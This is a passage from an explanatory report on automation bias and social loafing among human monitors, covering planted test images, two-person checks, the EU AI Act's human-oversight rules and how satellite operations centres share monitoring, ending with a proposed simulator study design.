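It is less clear that planting images makes people better at their job. The share of planted images that screeners found rose over the four years, but this may be because they gained experience or came to recognise the stored pictures. The study had no comparison group working without planted images.

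Scoring an individual fairly also takes many tests. Psychologists measure a score's reliability as the share of the variation between people that comes from real differences rather than chance. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.7 for a first indication, and at least 0.8 if a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining. The table shows how many planted images each screener needed on average, and how long an operator would take to see that many planted faults at one a week.

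| Reliability | Planted images needed | Time needed at one a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 125 | 2.4 years |
| 0.8 | 214 | 4.1 years |
| 0.9 | 481 | 9.3 years |

After six months at this rate, an operator would have seen 26 planted faults. Someone whose true detection rate is 80% could easily catch anywhere from 17 to 25 of them, so ranking or disciplining operators on these scores would be unfair. The team's overall score is more useful because ten operators would see 260 planted faults between them, enough to estimate their average detection rate to within about five percentage points.

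Planted faults also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 test images. After correcting for the mix of images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in trays and 8% for bags. Screeners may learn to look for these giveaways instead of weapons.

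A more dangerous failure can occur when the system announces that an item is not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only see planted threats may then assume the bag is safe. They recommend adding frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

Such a test would be harder to run in a control centre, because an operator who sees a false drop in pressure may open a real valve. The system would have to change only the display, alert the operator to the test before any command reached the equipment, and end the test at once if a real fault occurred. Some centres may reasonably run such tests only in a simulator.

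Where planting false readings is safe, a control centre could use them to measure what a second operator adds. If both operators are shown the same false reading and neither can see the other's response, the centre learns how often each person misses it and how often both do. It learns much less if the test ends for both as soon as one reports the reading, because it can't tell whether the other would have caught it.

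### Giving the second operator a separate check

*Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a review of checking at a British nuclear operator. Two-person checks had become superficial and routine. Staff relied on someone else to spot errors, and they disagreed about what terms such as "independent" required. The paper gives no error counts and promotes Watson and Sides's own method for improving checks, so it is better evidence that such problems occur than of how much they matter.

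Watson and Sides recommend making a check independent by having the second person work at a different time and place from the first and use different sources of information. Separating people keeps the first person's answer from shaping what the second expects to see. But the Berlin experiments showed that separation doesn't remove the temptation to leave the work to someone else.

Giving operators different data can also reduce the number of events they all miss. If misses were independent, two of Skitka's students with an aid would both miss about 17% of the events it failed to announce, while one student with the aid and one without would both miss only about 1%. The student without the aid would respond correctly to fewer of the events it did announce, but the partner would catch many of the events that student missed.

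A control room could copy this arrangement by having one operator work from alarms and the other from raw readings, with the two swapping roles regularly. Watching raw readings is tedious, and an operator who sees a real fault once a month is unlikely to stay as alert as students who saw an event every 40 seconds. The arrangement also fails if both operators depend on the same sensor. At Buncefield, the second operator would have needed a separate reading of the pipeline flow.

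The same principle can apply to an AI adviser if operators record their own diagnosis before seeing its answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design reduced overreliance, but people liked and trusted it less than designs that showed the answer immediately. Recording a diagnosis first also takes time, and it can't help with a fault that neither the operator nor the adviser has noticed.

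The timing of a check depends on whether anyone can undo a mistake. Watson and Sides distinguish checks that prevent an error from checks that reveal one afterwards. If an operator sets a valve wrongly, a colleague who inspects it an hour later may still be able to correct it. A colleague has to check an irreversible command before it is sent, and should work out the right value from the procedure before looking at what the first operator entered.

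### When is one accountable operator better than two?

Watson and Sides note that one person sometimes performs better than two, because the two depend on each other. The invented figures below show how this could happen when an aid fails to report 100 faults, assuming a correlation of 0.25 between two operators' misses.

| Arrangement | Faults each person misses | Faults nobody catches |
|---|---|---|
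| One accountable operator | 15 | 15 |
| Two operators who share the duty, with no individual feedback | 35 | 18 |
| Two operators, each individually accountable | 15 | 5 |

One accountable operator does slightly better here than two who leave the checking to each other. But two accountable operators do better still, as did the pairs who expected feedback in Cymek's later experiments. A centre that finds its pairs do no better than one person should therefore try making both operators accountable before removing one.

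A single operator may still be the better choice if a second would use the same data and alarms, if nobody can tell who made which check, or if the second person's time would prevent more harm elsewhere. The case for a single operator is stronger when one person can easily follow everything and faults stay visible for hours, because that person has several chances to notice them. It is weaker at night, since a lone operator may fall asleep or become ill.

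A compromise is to give each check one owner. One operator might be responsible for tanks 1 to 10 and the other for tanks 11 to 20, so that neither can assume the other has looked. This helps if there was too much for one person to watch. Otherwise it wastes the second operator, as splitting the batch did in the factory study. The owner of each check has to hand it over explicitly before a break, or nobody will be watching those tanks.

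### Showing what the aid knows

How an aid presents its advice may affect whether people check it. A status display reports the aid's assessment of the situation, while a command display also recommends a response. With a status display, the operator still has to choose a response, and may notice that something doesn't fit.

Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 simulator experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder tested two displays with pilots while ice built up on the aircraft. One reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other recommended an action. Pilots performed better with either display than without an aid when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did more harm when it came with a recommended action. Rovira and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2007 with military command decisions.

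Manzey and colleagues could not reproduce this difference in their space-capsule simulation. One aid gave students only a diagnosis, another also listed actions to take, and a third also carried out those actions once the student agreed. Students followed the first wrong diagnosis about equally often with all three aids.

The capsule task differed from the icing task in a way that may matter. Even the simplest aid in the capsule named a specific fault, and students then picked the matching repair from a menu, which gave them little reason to reconsider the diagnosis. Each group also had only about 14 students, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference. Status displays may reduce commission errors in some tasks, but a centre shouldn't rely on them to do so.

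These countermeasures also worsen performance when the aid is right. Students whose aid did everything identified faults faster, kept the oxygen level steadier and did better on their other tasks. But when the aid was withdrawn, only the other groups had become better at controlling the system by hand. A centre that expects to lose its aid occasionally might accept slower work to preserve that skill.

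An aid can also display its confidence level. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested this with 30 instructor pilots and an aid for dealing with ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others saw its confidence level change with conditions. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working.

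A confidence figure for each piece of advice gives operators a reason to check some advice more than the rest, which a general warning does not. But it only works if the aid tends to report lower confidence when it is wrong. An aid reading a stuck gauge may report high confidence in a false level. The figure is also more likely to reduce commission errors than omission errors, because when an aid has not detected a fault, there is no advice to attach a figure to.

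### What crew training changes

An operator who has noticed a problem still has to tell someone. Crew resource management trains teams to use all the information, equipment and people available to them. Airlines developed it after accidents in which crews did not work together, even though the aircraft worked well enough. According to Shively and colleagues, early courses concentrated on personality and leadership style, and pilots did not like them much. Later courses taught specific behaviour that instructors could observe in a simulator.

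In a technique called "verbalize, verify, monitor", a pilot who wants to change an autopilot setting first says so. The other pilot confirms that the change fits the plan, and both then watch what the aircraft does. Crews also learn to expect errors, to point them out without blame, and to take over work from an overloaded colleague.

This could reduce social loafing, because the second pilot has to give an answer that the first can hear. But Shively and colleagues offer no data on that, and the evidence that the training works at all is mixed. Salas and colleagues (2006), in *Does Crew Resource Management Training Work?*, reviewed 28 published accounts and could not establish whether the training made organisations safer. To show an effect on loafing, researchers would have to compare how carefully people monitor alone and with a partner, both before and after training.

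The technique may have only a limited effect, because it starts when somebody proposes an action and so doesn't prompt anyone to speak when a gauge has stopped moving. It can also become a primed check, as in hospitals, because a pilot who says "I intend to turn right" has already supplied the expected answer. A control room could adapt the technique by having one operator ask another at set times, "What is the level in Tank 12, and what was it an hour ago?" The second operator would have to look at the readings to answer.

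### Two-person checks in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, makes some of these remedies a legal duty. According to *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025), the people overseeing such a system should remain aware of their tendency towards automation bias, decide when not to use its output, override it when necessary, and be able to stop it.

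Article 14 also contains a two-person rule, but only for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks out a face in a crowd by comparing it with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not require a second operator in an ordinary control room.

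These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law has postponed their start date of 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. For high-risk AI covered by the product rules in Annex I, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

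The evidence supports separate verification more than it supports simply adding a second checker. In the Sydney children's hospital, nurses hardly ever did the independent checks that policy required, and the joint checks they did instead had no detectable effect on errors. Watson and Sides found no evidence on how well the nuclear industry's various two-person checks work. That is a weak basis for relying on those checks, though it doesn't show that they fail.

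Two people checking a face match are also likely to make some of the same mistakes. Both look at the same two pictures, which the software selected because the faces look alike, and both know that it declared a match. The Act's preamble suggests that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people confirmed the match, but not that either looked closely.

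*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* contrasts two ways of enforcing Article 14. An inspector could use a checklist, with items such as whether staff have heard about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Or researchers could have overseers monitor the system for a set time and record whether they detect its errors and override them correctly. The second method costs more, but Skitka's trained students would have passed a checklist and still missed unannounced events. A test of the two-person rule could include known false matches and compare how many get past one verifier with how many get past two.

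## How monitoring is shared in a satellite operations centre

Satellite operators depend on telemetry, the measurements and messages that a spacecraft sends to the ground, because they can't inspect the spacecraft in person. Software on the spacecraft checks many of these measurements, software on the ground checks them again, and people look at some of them.

At the European Space Agency (ESA), the person on duty is a spacecraft controller, whom ESA calls the "driver" of the spacecraft. Controllers follow procedures written by engineers and use a database, maintained by spacecraft analysts, that describes all the data passing between the spacecraft and the ground. An error in this database could cause the controller, the engineers and the alarm software to misinterpret the same data.

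### A routine contact

Sentinel-5P, an ESA satellite that measures air pollution, is within range of a given ground station for only a few minutes at a time. Its controllers check it and send commands during two contacts a day. Mesples, Moore and colleagues (2023) list the steps of a contact in *Automation of the Sentinel-5P Routine Pass Activities*. The controller connects the control system to the ground station, confirms that the satellite's signal has arrived, and checks the satellite's status. The controller then sends commands to download the system log and the telemetry recorded since the last contact, deletes old recordings once a day, and disconnects. Between contacts, the satellite follows a timeline of commands already loaded from the ground.

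A controller can't read everything that arrives. According to an ESA brochure, monitoring a satellite can involve as many as 5,000 telemetry parameters a minute. Software checks each value against set limits and raises an alarm if the value is outside them. A controller could come to rely on these alarms instead of looking at the data. A reading frozen at a normal value, like that of the gauge at Buncefield, would not trigger an alarm.

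Controllers must also confirm that their commands have reached the spacecraft. *Herschel On-Call SOE Instructions* (Keck, 2011) explains what to do if the daily upload to Herschel, an ESA space telescope, stops for no known reason. The controller uses a counter in the telemetry to find the last command the spacecraft received. Before continuing with the next one, the controller sends a harmless test command to check that no others are waiting unseen. Keck warns twice not to trust the colours on the display. This cross-check is thorough, but it starts only when the upload has visibly stopped.

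After each contact, the Herschel controller emailed a report of any alarms, failed commands and missing data. Engineers also warned the next controller about alarms they expected from planned work, so the controller could ignore them. This avoided needless phone calls. However, a controller who expects an alarm has less reason to investigate it, and a real fault could look the same as the expected alarm.

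### Which checks have a second person?

Herschel's controllers had an engineer on call at all hours. The table, based on Keck's instructions, shows how they divided some of the checks.

| What needed checking | Controller | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms during the contact | Watched them live | Read the controller's report before the next contact |
| Failed commands and critical events since the last contact | Checked the spacecraft's event log | Checked printouts on the next working day |
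| Recorded values outside their limits | Did not have to check | Checked printouts on the next working day |
| Agreement between the gyroscopes and star trackers, which both measure orientation | Did not have to check | A specialist checked on the next working day |
| Whether a ground fault had caused a loss of telemetry | Checked first | Repeated the check |

The controller and then the engineer checked for failed commands and lost telemetry. The controller could rely on the engineer to catch anything missed, while the engineer could assume that the controller had already caught it. Only one person had to check the recorded values, and a problem in Friday's printouts could wait until Monday. For live alarms, the engineer started from the controller's report, which would not include any alarm the controller had missed.

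The American GPS satellites have a much larger crew. Luccio's *Talking to the Satellites* describes a visit to their control room around 2023. Six crews shared the work, and ten people were on duty for 38 satellites during the visit. The crew commander managed the schedule and set priorities, and a crew chief helped with these tasks and with reports. Payload operators monitored the accuracy of the navigation signals, while three vehicle operators looked after the satellites themselves, including their position and hardware. Others maintained the ground network or answered requests from users.

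Most of this is division of labour rather than redundancy, but the payload and vehicle operators have partly separate evidence about the same satellite. Stations around the world receive the navigation signals continuously, whereas the crew contacts each satellite to check its hardware only once a day or somewhat more often. Payload operators might therefore notice the effects of a failing clock before the vehicle operators next see the satellite's telemetry.

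The three vehicle operators provide a second look only if they monitor the same satellites. If they do, each could leave some checking to the other two. They could also defer to the commander, since 85 to 90% of the squadron were in their first posting.

### When a spacecraft switches to a backup

Engineers cannot reach most satellites to repair them, so designers fit spare units and write software that can switch to the spares. Heinrich, McAndrew and Pretty (2021), in *Human Factors Considerations in Satellite Operations Human-Computer Interaction Technologies*, describe what usually happens when a unit fails. The spacecraft switches to a spare and triggers an alarm. Operators immediately verify that the switch has worked, then work out what went wrong and return the satellite to normal.

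Herschel had two star trackers, cameras that worked out which way the telescope was pointing. If the spacecraft rejected the first and switched to the second, alarms on the ground prompted the controller to call the engineer, who had to be able to reach the control centre within an hour.

The engineer then looked for signs that radiation had corrupted the first tracker's memory. According to Keck, these were 21 copies of a particular message, sent about 50 seconds apart over about 17 minutes. If the engineer found them, the first tracker could go back into use. Otherwise Herschel stayed on the backup, and the engineer made sure that a specialist or the operations manager knew before the next contact.

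A controller could assume that the automatic switch had worked because such switches usually do. In *Mission Assurance Practices for Satellite Operations*, a guide for American space programmes, Childers (2013) recommends checking six things before calling a satellite safe: that telemetry is arriving and believable, that commands get through, and that the satellite's orientation, power, temperature and payload are under control. A script can speed up these checks, but Childers says it should not replace looking at the telemetry. An operator who has seen the script report "safe" many times might look at the telemetry only briefly.

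A team of specialists then investigates the cause. Its leader should ask every member present whether they agree with the findings, and record any objections. This makes it harder for a specialist to stay silent and rely on the others, though they can still agree without having examined the data. A separate board approves any change to a satellite that is already safe.

Some faults can also stop an alarm from reaching the ground. Keck notes that if both of Herschel's star trackers failed, there might be no telemetry at the start of a contact. The controller would then see no signal instead of an alarm, and could easily suspect the ground station. The engineer therefore has good reason to repeat the controller's check of the ground equipment.

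### Two people for one command

For all but the most routine work, Childers recommends that at least two knowledgeable people verify prepared commands and record that they have done so. For complex or critical commands, Childers also recommends that two people confirm that the right command is about to be sent.

Childers mentions a mission in which an operator used the wrong console and sent a command to the wrong satellite. A colleague who compared only the text of the command with the procedure could have approved it. To catch the error, the colleague would also have had to check which satellite the console controlled.

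Automation limits what the second person can do. When software sends a long sequence of commands, two people may be able to approve only the start of the sequence, not each command. They then depend on whoever wrote and tested the sequence. They could also rely on each other, if the first expects the second to catch mistakes and the second assumes the first made none.

Some two-person rules exist mainly for security. The Aerospace Corporation's *Two-Person Rule* (2022) requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone uses a system that can command the spacecraft. The same organisation's security guidance calls for dual authentication before the spacecraft executes an irreversible command. These rules make it harder for one intruder or disloyal employee to take control. They do less against mistakes, because two people can log in without either checking whether the command is correct.

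### Collision warnings

Operators also have to watch for other objects in orbit. Tracking organisations predict where satellites and debris will be and warn operators when two objects may pass dangerously close. An operator can then move its satellite or accept the risk.

In Britain, the National Space Operations Centre (NSpOC), which has about 70 civilian and military staff, does this tracking around the clock. According to FOD News, it issued 2,117 collision alerts in February 2026 and 1,847 in March, or roughly 60 to 75 a day. NSpOC reported in *How we protected the UK and space in June 2026* (2026) that collision risks to UK-licensed satellites were 12% higher in June than in May.

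An operator could wrongly conclude from the absence of a warning that nothing is close. SpaceX (2026) told the American communications regulator in a report that the US military can take from a day to several weeks after a launch to catalogue new satellites and check them for possible collisions. Some operators also share no predicted positions for their satellites, or share impossible ones.

SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites made 207,152 avoidance manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026, or about 1,140 a day. They made 148,696 in the previous six months, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*.

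These figures are a better measure of workload than of danger. SpaceX moves a satellite when the chance of a collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, whereas it gives the industry standard as 1 in 10,000. Many of the manoeuvres therefore respond to risks that other operators would accept. Changes in the threshold also make trends hard to interpret. In *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*, de Selding made this point about an earlier rise.

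Software appears to handle nearly all of Starlink's manoeuvres. Privett, in *Musk’s SpaceX applies to launch 1m satellites into orbit*, quotes a filing in which SpaceX claims more than 1,000 automated avoidance manoeuvres a day in 2025. SpaceX's figures for the second half of that year give roughly 810 a day, so the two documents may use different counting methods. Few other companies publish such figures, so the industry-wide automated share is unknown. It is also unclear what share of warnings, as opposed to manoeuvres, software handles without a person.

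SpaceX has an unusual way of sharing collision avoidance with operators whose satellites cross Starlink's orbits. The other operator is responsible well before a predicted close approach, and SpaceX takes over nearer the time. If the other operator does nothing, the Starlink satellite can still move. This is sequential redundancy between organisations, and each knows when it is responsible. But the other operator could take less care because it expects SpaceX to act later, and both could be relying on the same wrong prediction.

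### Fewer people, more satellites

SpaceX's averages for manoeuvres per satellite imply that Starlink has nearly 10,000 satellites. At the GPS ratio of ten people to 38 satellites, it would need about 2,600 people on every shift. In 2025, Stilwell and colleagues wrote that space operators, like people in aviation, are moving from doing tasks to monitoring the systems that do them. They warned that complacency becomes a new risk as people move further from the data.

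In April 2018, ESA put one controller per shift in charge of three space observatories, XMM-Newton, INTEGRAL and Gaia, which it had never designed to run together. Edirimanne, Coe and colleagues (2023) explain in *Multi-Mission Spacecraft Operations by a single operator* how the agency made the work manageable. Planners kept critical activities on different spacecraft from overlapping. For most faults in XMM-Newton's instruments, controllers now only had to make the instrument safe and leave the rest to automation or an on-call engineer. Training time fell from ten months to six.

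The controller also had a two-hour window for sending commands to Gaia. During this window, ordinary alarms from the other two observatories were off, and only a short list of critical "Super Alarms" could interrupt. This protected the controller from nuisance alerts like those that filled the Washington control tower. However, a fault not on the list could go unnoticed until the window closed, so whoever wrote the list had to judge in advance which faults could wait.

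Many of the automated procedures needed the controller's approval before they ran. A busy controller could approve one without checking that it suited the fault, which could lead to a commission error. The controller had no second controller to rely on, but did have an on-call engineer.

Edirimanne and colleagues report little lasting harm to the science. XMM-Newton lost more observing time at first, especially when no engineer was available at weekends, but recovered once software could restart its instruments. Another automatic procedure stopped Gaia's downloads when bad weather weakened the signal. Data losses were over 66% lower in 2021–2022 than in 2019–2020, although the weather may have differed too. The researchers also say that safety did not suffer, but lost observing time is a poor measure of safety because it doesn't show how often a controller noticed a fault late.

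Sentinel-5P's operators planned to go further and have nobody on duty for some contacts outside working hours. The software would send each automated command only if the previous step had succeeded. After any failure, it would stop and leave the rest to a person. Mesples and colleagues expected the first unattended contacts during 2023, after the pandemic and the loss of key staff had delayed the project.

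Mesples and colleagues also point out that when no alert arrives during unattended monitoring, either everything is fine or the automation has stopped working. FirstEnergy's operators faced the same ambiguity before the 2003 blackout. Mesples and colleagues suggest a regular "heartbeat" message to confirm that the system is running, or a procedure that requires staff to check it. A heartbeat would not show whether the software was checking the right thing. Operators would also need regular refresher training, because they would still have to take over when the automation stopped.

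Machine-learning tools can add another layer of monitoring. They learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag unusual patterns, such as a battery that warms up at the wrong point in the orbit. This could reveal faults missed by ordinary alarms, which compare each value with a fixed limit. But an operator might take the absence of a flag as a sign that the whole spacecraft is healthy.

Staff do not always rely on new automation. At a South African ground station, technicians used to record on paper when each satellite's signal began and ended. Molefe (2023), in *Human Factors and Behaviors in Operations*, describes software that recorded the times automatically and set up the receiving equipment three minutes before each contact. A month after the station introduced it, the staff were reportedly not using it. They found the display confusing, did not trust the developer, and could not see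 whether the software was connected. The station improved the software, retrained the staff and banned the paper log. Staff then used the software more, but the ban also removed a handwritten record that could have exposed the software's mistakes.

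## What is known about satellite operators, and how to find out more

No published experiment seems to have measured automation bias or social loafing in a satellite operations centre. Most papers that raise these concerns take their evidence from aviation, medicine or shipping. A few researchers have studied real satellite operators, but to answer other questions.

### Where the claim about doubled errors comes from

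In a review, Heinrich and colleagues make the most direct case for concern, arguing that night work, disrupted sleep and crew dynamics may worsen both automation bias and social loafing in satellite operations. Operators can spend a whole shift on routine contacts. Heinrich and colleagues compare this monotony with that of flying drones remotely, and cite research in which 92% of Predator drone operators reported moderate to total boredom. But they collected no data on satellite operators, and they say further research is needed to find out how far either effect occurs among them.

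Their review also states that groups make twice as many vigilance errors as people working alone. For this it cites the published version of Skitka's experiment, which found no significant difference between students flying alone and in pairs. The doubling comes from Harkins and Szymanski's experiment with flashes on a screen, which Skitka mentions as background. That experiment is evidence that people can loaf on a monitoring task, but it involved no automated aid, so it is little help in estimating how many faults two satellite operators with an alarm system would miss.

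Molefe repeats Heinrich and colleagues' call for more research. Molefe interviewed the South African technicians about why they had not used their new recording software, but did not measure their monitoring performance.

Stilwell and colleagues did not measure satellite operators either, but argue from research on air traffic controllers, who also keep watch around the clock, depend on technology and have sudden changes in workload. The comparison is most convincing on fatigue, because anyone who works at night has to stay awake when the body is least alert, roughly 3 to 5 a.m. Their warning about complacency is a reasonable prediction, but they offer no evidence that satellite operators check less than they should.

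### What studies of real operators found

The best data on how satellite operators handle faults come from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. *Human Performance Analysis of Processes for Retrieving Beidou Satellite Navigation System* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 180 failures of one type of instrument, taken from 635 fault records covering 16 months. An alarm alerted a team of three operators to each failure. The team took an average of 3 minutes to identify the problem, a second control centre took 23 minutes to repair the equipment on the satellite, and the first team then took 53 minutes to restore the navigation service.

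The first team worked faster when its most skilled member was better at handling this type of failure. The team's average skill made no detectable difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the most skilled operator may do the specialised work alone, or that the others may follow that person's instructions. Either would be a sensible way to repair a known fault, but leaving the expert to look for new faults as well would be less sensible. The study could not test whether the others did this.

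Repairs at the second centre took longer between midnight and 4 a.m. than between 8 and 10 a.m. Wu and colleagues chose 8 to 10 a.m. as the baseline for every other time of day because the work went fastest then, so this is weaker evidence of a night-time effect than it seems. Restoring the service took longer around shift handovers, but that result is also hard to interpret because the morning handover fell within the same fast period.

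The BeiDou study can't show how many faults operators miss, because it included only faults that triggered an alarm and that staff resolved. It also can't show what a second or third operator adds, because every team had three.

*Intelligent Command and Control Systems For Satellite Ground Operations* (Mitchell, 1999) summarises several simulator experiments with satellite controllers that NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center funded in the 1990s. In one, eight controllers worked through eight scenarios of about ten minutes, using either their usual displays or new ones designed to keep them more engaged. Each scenario included eight faults, a control procedure and some record-keeping.

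Controllers made fewer mistakes in the procedures with the new displays. Mitchell says they also monitored better, but reports longer detection times and lower detection rates, which would mean they monitored worse. This is probably a wording error, but it makes the monitoring result unsafe to rely on. Mitchell also says the new displays reduced the number of staff needed from two to one, but the experiment as described compared displays, not crew sizes. Faults occurred roughly every 75 seconds, so the controllers had little time to get bored or start trusting the system.

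Two other experiments compared a human colleague with a computer assistant. Mitchell reports that a controller with an assistant program called GT-MOCA performed about as well as the standard two-person team. *ALLY*, a paper on a similar program, found that operators of a simulated NASA ground system did at least as well with the program as with a human associate. These results suggest that a centre doesn't always need a second person. They don't show whether the human associates were loafing, although a computer could more easily match a colleague who was.

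Mitchell's team also watched controllers work with Genie, a program meant to run contacts with a NASA satellite while nobody was there. The team observed 37 contacts during two visits, in 1996 and 1997. Controllers chose not to use Genie for seven contacts, used it only for advice in 11, and let it run by itself in 19. A person had to step in during every contact on the first visit, and the second visit was much the same.

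These controllers were evidently not relying on Genie blindly. But its frequent failures constantly reminded them to check it, and a researcher was watching them. An aid that failed once a year would be a harder test of their attention.

### Do operators lose satellites?

Human error has contributed to the loss of spacecraft. Heinrich and colleagues mention faulty software loads and wrong coordinates set before launch, and cite a news report about a Russian weather satellite worth $45 million. They also list mistakes people made in several other missions, including the Phobos 1 Mars probe and the Mir space station.

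These cases show that mistakes on the ground can be expensive, but they do not show that automation bias or social loafing caused the mistakes. Entering the wrong coordinates is an ordinary error. As with the Washington collision, it is hard to tell afterwards whether anyone checked less carefully because colleagues were sharing the task.

Heinrich and colleagues point out that satellite programmes are often confidential, so outsiders may never learn the full effect of human error. A shortage of published cases would therefore not show that errors are rare. Research is also incomplete for operations that are discussed openly. According to *Investigating UX UI design for Columbus Operations* (2025), nobody had comprehensively analysed human factors in the current ground software for Columbus, the European laboratory on the International Space Station.

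### Which laboratory findings should carry over?

Without direct measurements, the best alternative is to compare satellite operations with the experiments. The table lists the likely effect of each difference, using the Berlin chemical-plant simulation as the baseline. Some of these predictions are much better supported than others.

| Feature of satellite operations | Automation bias | Social loafing |
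|---|---|---|
| Faults are rare | Stronger | Probably stronger |
| Many faults stay visible for hours | Less harmful | Less harmful, but can occur between shifts |
| Other tasks come in bursts | Stronger during contacts | Stronger during contacts |
| Logs may not show who checked what | Little direct effect | Stronger |
| Operators can talk | Could go either way | Weaker if they divide up the checks |
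| Operators are experts | Little change | Could go either way |
| Staff work at night | Probably stronger | Stronger if several people share the watch |
| Spacecraft protect themselves | Stronger, but often less harmful | Probably stronger, but often less harmful |

The BeiDou records average about 1.3 faults a day across the whole system. Faults that trigger no alarm should be much rarer, so an operator could work for years without experiencing the kind of failure that made the space-capsule students more careful. Their rarity also makes a second check seem pointless.

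Onboard protection has a similar effect, because an operator who knows the spacecraft can recover from some failures by itself has good reason to check less. The remaining danger is a fault the onboard software wasn't designed to handle, or a second failure after the spacecraft has used its spare.

Satellite operators can have more time to notice a fault than participants in the Berlin simulation, where a diagnosis disappeared within seconds. A drifting battery temperature may show up in every contact for days. If each of three shifts had an independent 60% chance of noticing it, all three would miss it only 6% of the time. But the shifts may not be independent, just as the officers on the Royal Majesty were not independent of each other. If no alarm sounds, each shift may assume that the one before has already looked. Some faults also need a response before the contact ends.

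Satellite operators most resemble the Berlin volunteers during contacts, because they have to send commands and download data while they monitor. Between contacts, they have fewer competing tasks and more time to check, but boredom may become a problem.

Sharing the watch should cause more loafing when nobody can tell who did the checking. A control system may record every command without recording who looked at which graph. In the BeiDou study, the researchers took times from log entries the operators wrote and linked those times to the team on duty. A log like that can show that a team was slow, but not whether one person was watching while two were not.

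Unlike the Berlin volunteers, satellite operators can talk to each other. If two operators agree that one will check the power system and the other the temperatures, they have less reason to leave either unchecked, though only one person is then watching each. Talking also makes their judgements less independent. If one says a strange reading is a bad signal, the other may stop looking into it.

Expertise is unlikely to protect satellite operators from automation bias, since professional pilots and radiologists showed it too. ESA's *Human dependability* (2010) warns that too much experience with a system may lead to overconfidence and drifting attention. The effect of expertise on social loafing is harder to predict. Professionals have more reason than students to care about the result, but they also have more capable colleagues to rely on. Not all operators have long experience. Mitchell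 wrote in 1999 that staff turnover time in NASA's satellite operations had dropped from 25 years to less than 12 months.

Night work should make monitoring worse however many operators are on shift. Heinrich and colleagues cite an estimate that human-error incidents are 30% more common on night shifts than on morning shifts. In *Social loafing under fatigue*, going without sleep harmed performance more when people worked in groups than when they worked individually.

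Tiredness during training may matter as well. Schneider, Saenz-Otero and colleagues (2018), in *Strategy Development Pilot Study of Sleep-Restricted Operators Using Small Satellites with Displays*, had eight young adults steer two small test satellites around simulated debris on a laboratory floor. Each did this once after three nights of normal sleep and once after three nights with about four hours in bed. In the second session, those who had first practised rested and were now short of sleep lasted an average of 56 seconds before a collision or other failure, compared with 43 seconds for those who had first practised tired and were now rested. With only eight people, this is only a hint that operators should learn new tasks when they are well rested.

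Automation bias seems more likely than social loafing in satellite operations. It requires only an aid that is usually right and an operator who has something else to do or little to keep them alert, and most centres have both. Social loafing requires at least two people to share responsibility for the same check. The GPS vehicle operators may do so, but Herschel's lone controller could loaf only by relying on the engineer or the next shift.

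### Why waiting for real faults would take decades

The obvious way to find out more is to record how many real faults operators miss. To learn whether adding a second operator cuts the miss rate from, say, 10% to 5%, a centre would have to compare faults that occurred with one operator on duty to those that occurred with two.

The number of faults needed in each condition is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

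Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists, and 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the study's power). With miss rates of 0.10 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 faults in each condition.

A fault is usable if the aid did not report it, operators could have seen it in the data, and someone eventually found it. The table is based on an assumed 20 usable faults a year at one centre, split equally between the two conditions.

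| Miss rates to compare | Faults needed in each condition | Time needed at 20 faults a year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | about 80 | 8 years |
| 20% and 10% | about 200 | 20 years |
| 10% and 5% | about 430 | 43 years |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 | 230 years |

The assumption of 20 a year could be far too low or too high for a particular centre. BeiDou recorded about 476 faults a year, which would supply 860 in less than two years if all of them were usable. But a fault that triggers an alarm doesn't test whether operators would have found it without the alarm.

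Centres could speed this up by pooling their records. Stilwell and colleagues propose an international trust that would collect anonymous data on operators' performance. Twenty centres that each recorded 20 usable faults a year would have 860 in a little over two years. But the records would leave out any fault that both operators missed and nobody found later, so the true miss rate could be higher than the measured one. Centres may also put two people on duty when they expect trouble, which would make pairs look worse than they are.

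Archived telemetry could still be an inexpensive place to start. When engineers discover a fault, they can look back to see when it first became visible and which shifts failed to report it. Measuring how long each fault went unreported gives more information than recording only whether a shift caught it, so a useful comparison would need fewer faults. The comparison would not settle whether the number of people on duty caused the delay.

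### A simulator study

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planting faults in a simulator, where they know what went wrong and when. The simulated satellite should have perhaps 40 readings instead of thousands, so that operators have a realistic chance of monitoring it without an aid. Operators should also have commands to send and logs to write, because competing work is one of the main reasons people skip checks.

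The study would vary whether one or two operators are on duty, whether they have the aid, and whether a supervisor will see each person's results, which makes eight conditions. Operators who are not individually accountable would know that the supervisor will see only an average for the whole study.

Each comparison answers a different question:

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does the aid cause automation bias? | Faults that one operator misses with and without the aid |
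| Does a partner cause loafing? | Faults that each person misses alone and in a pair |
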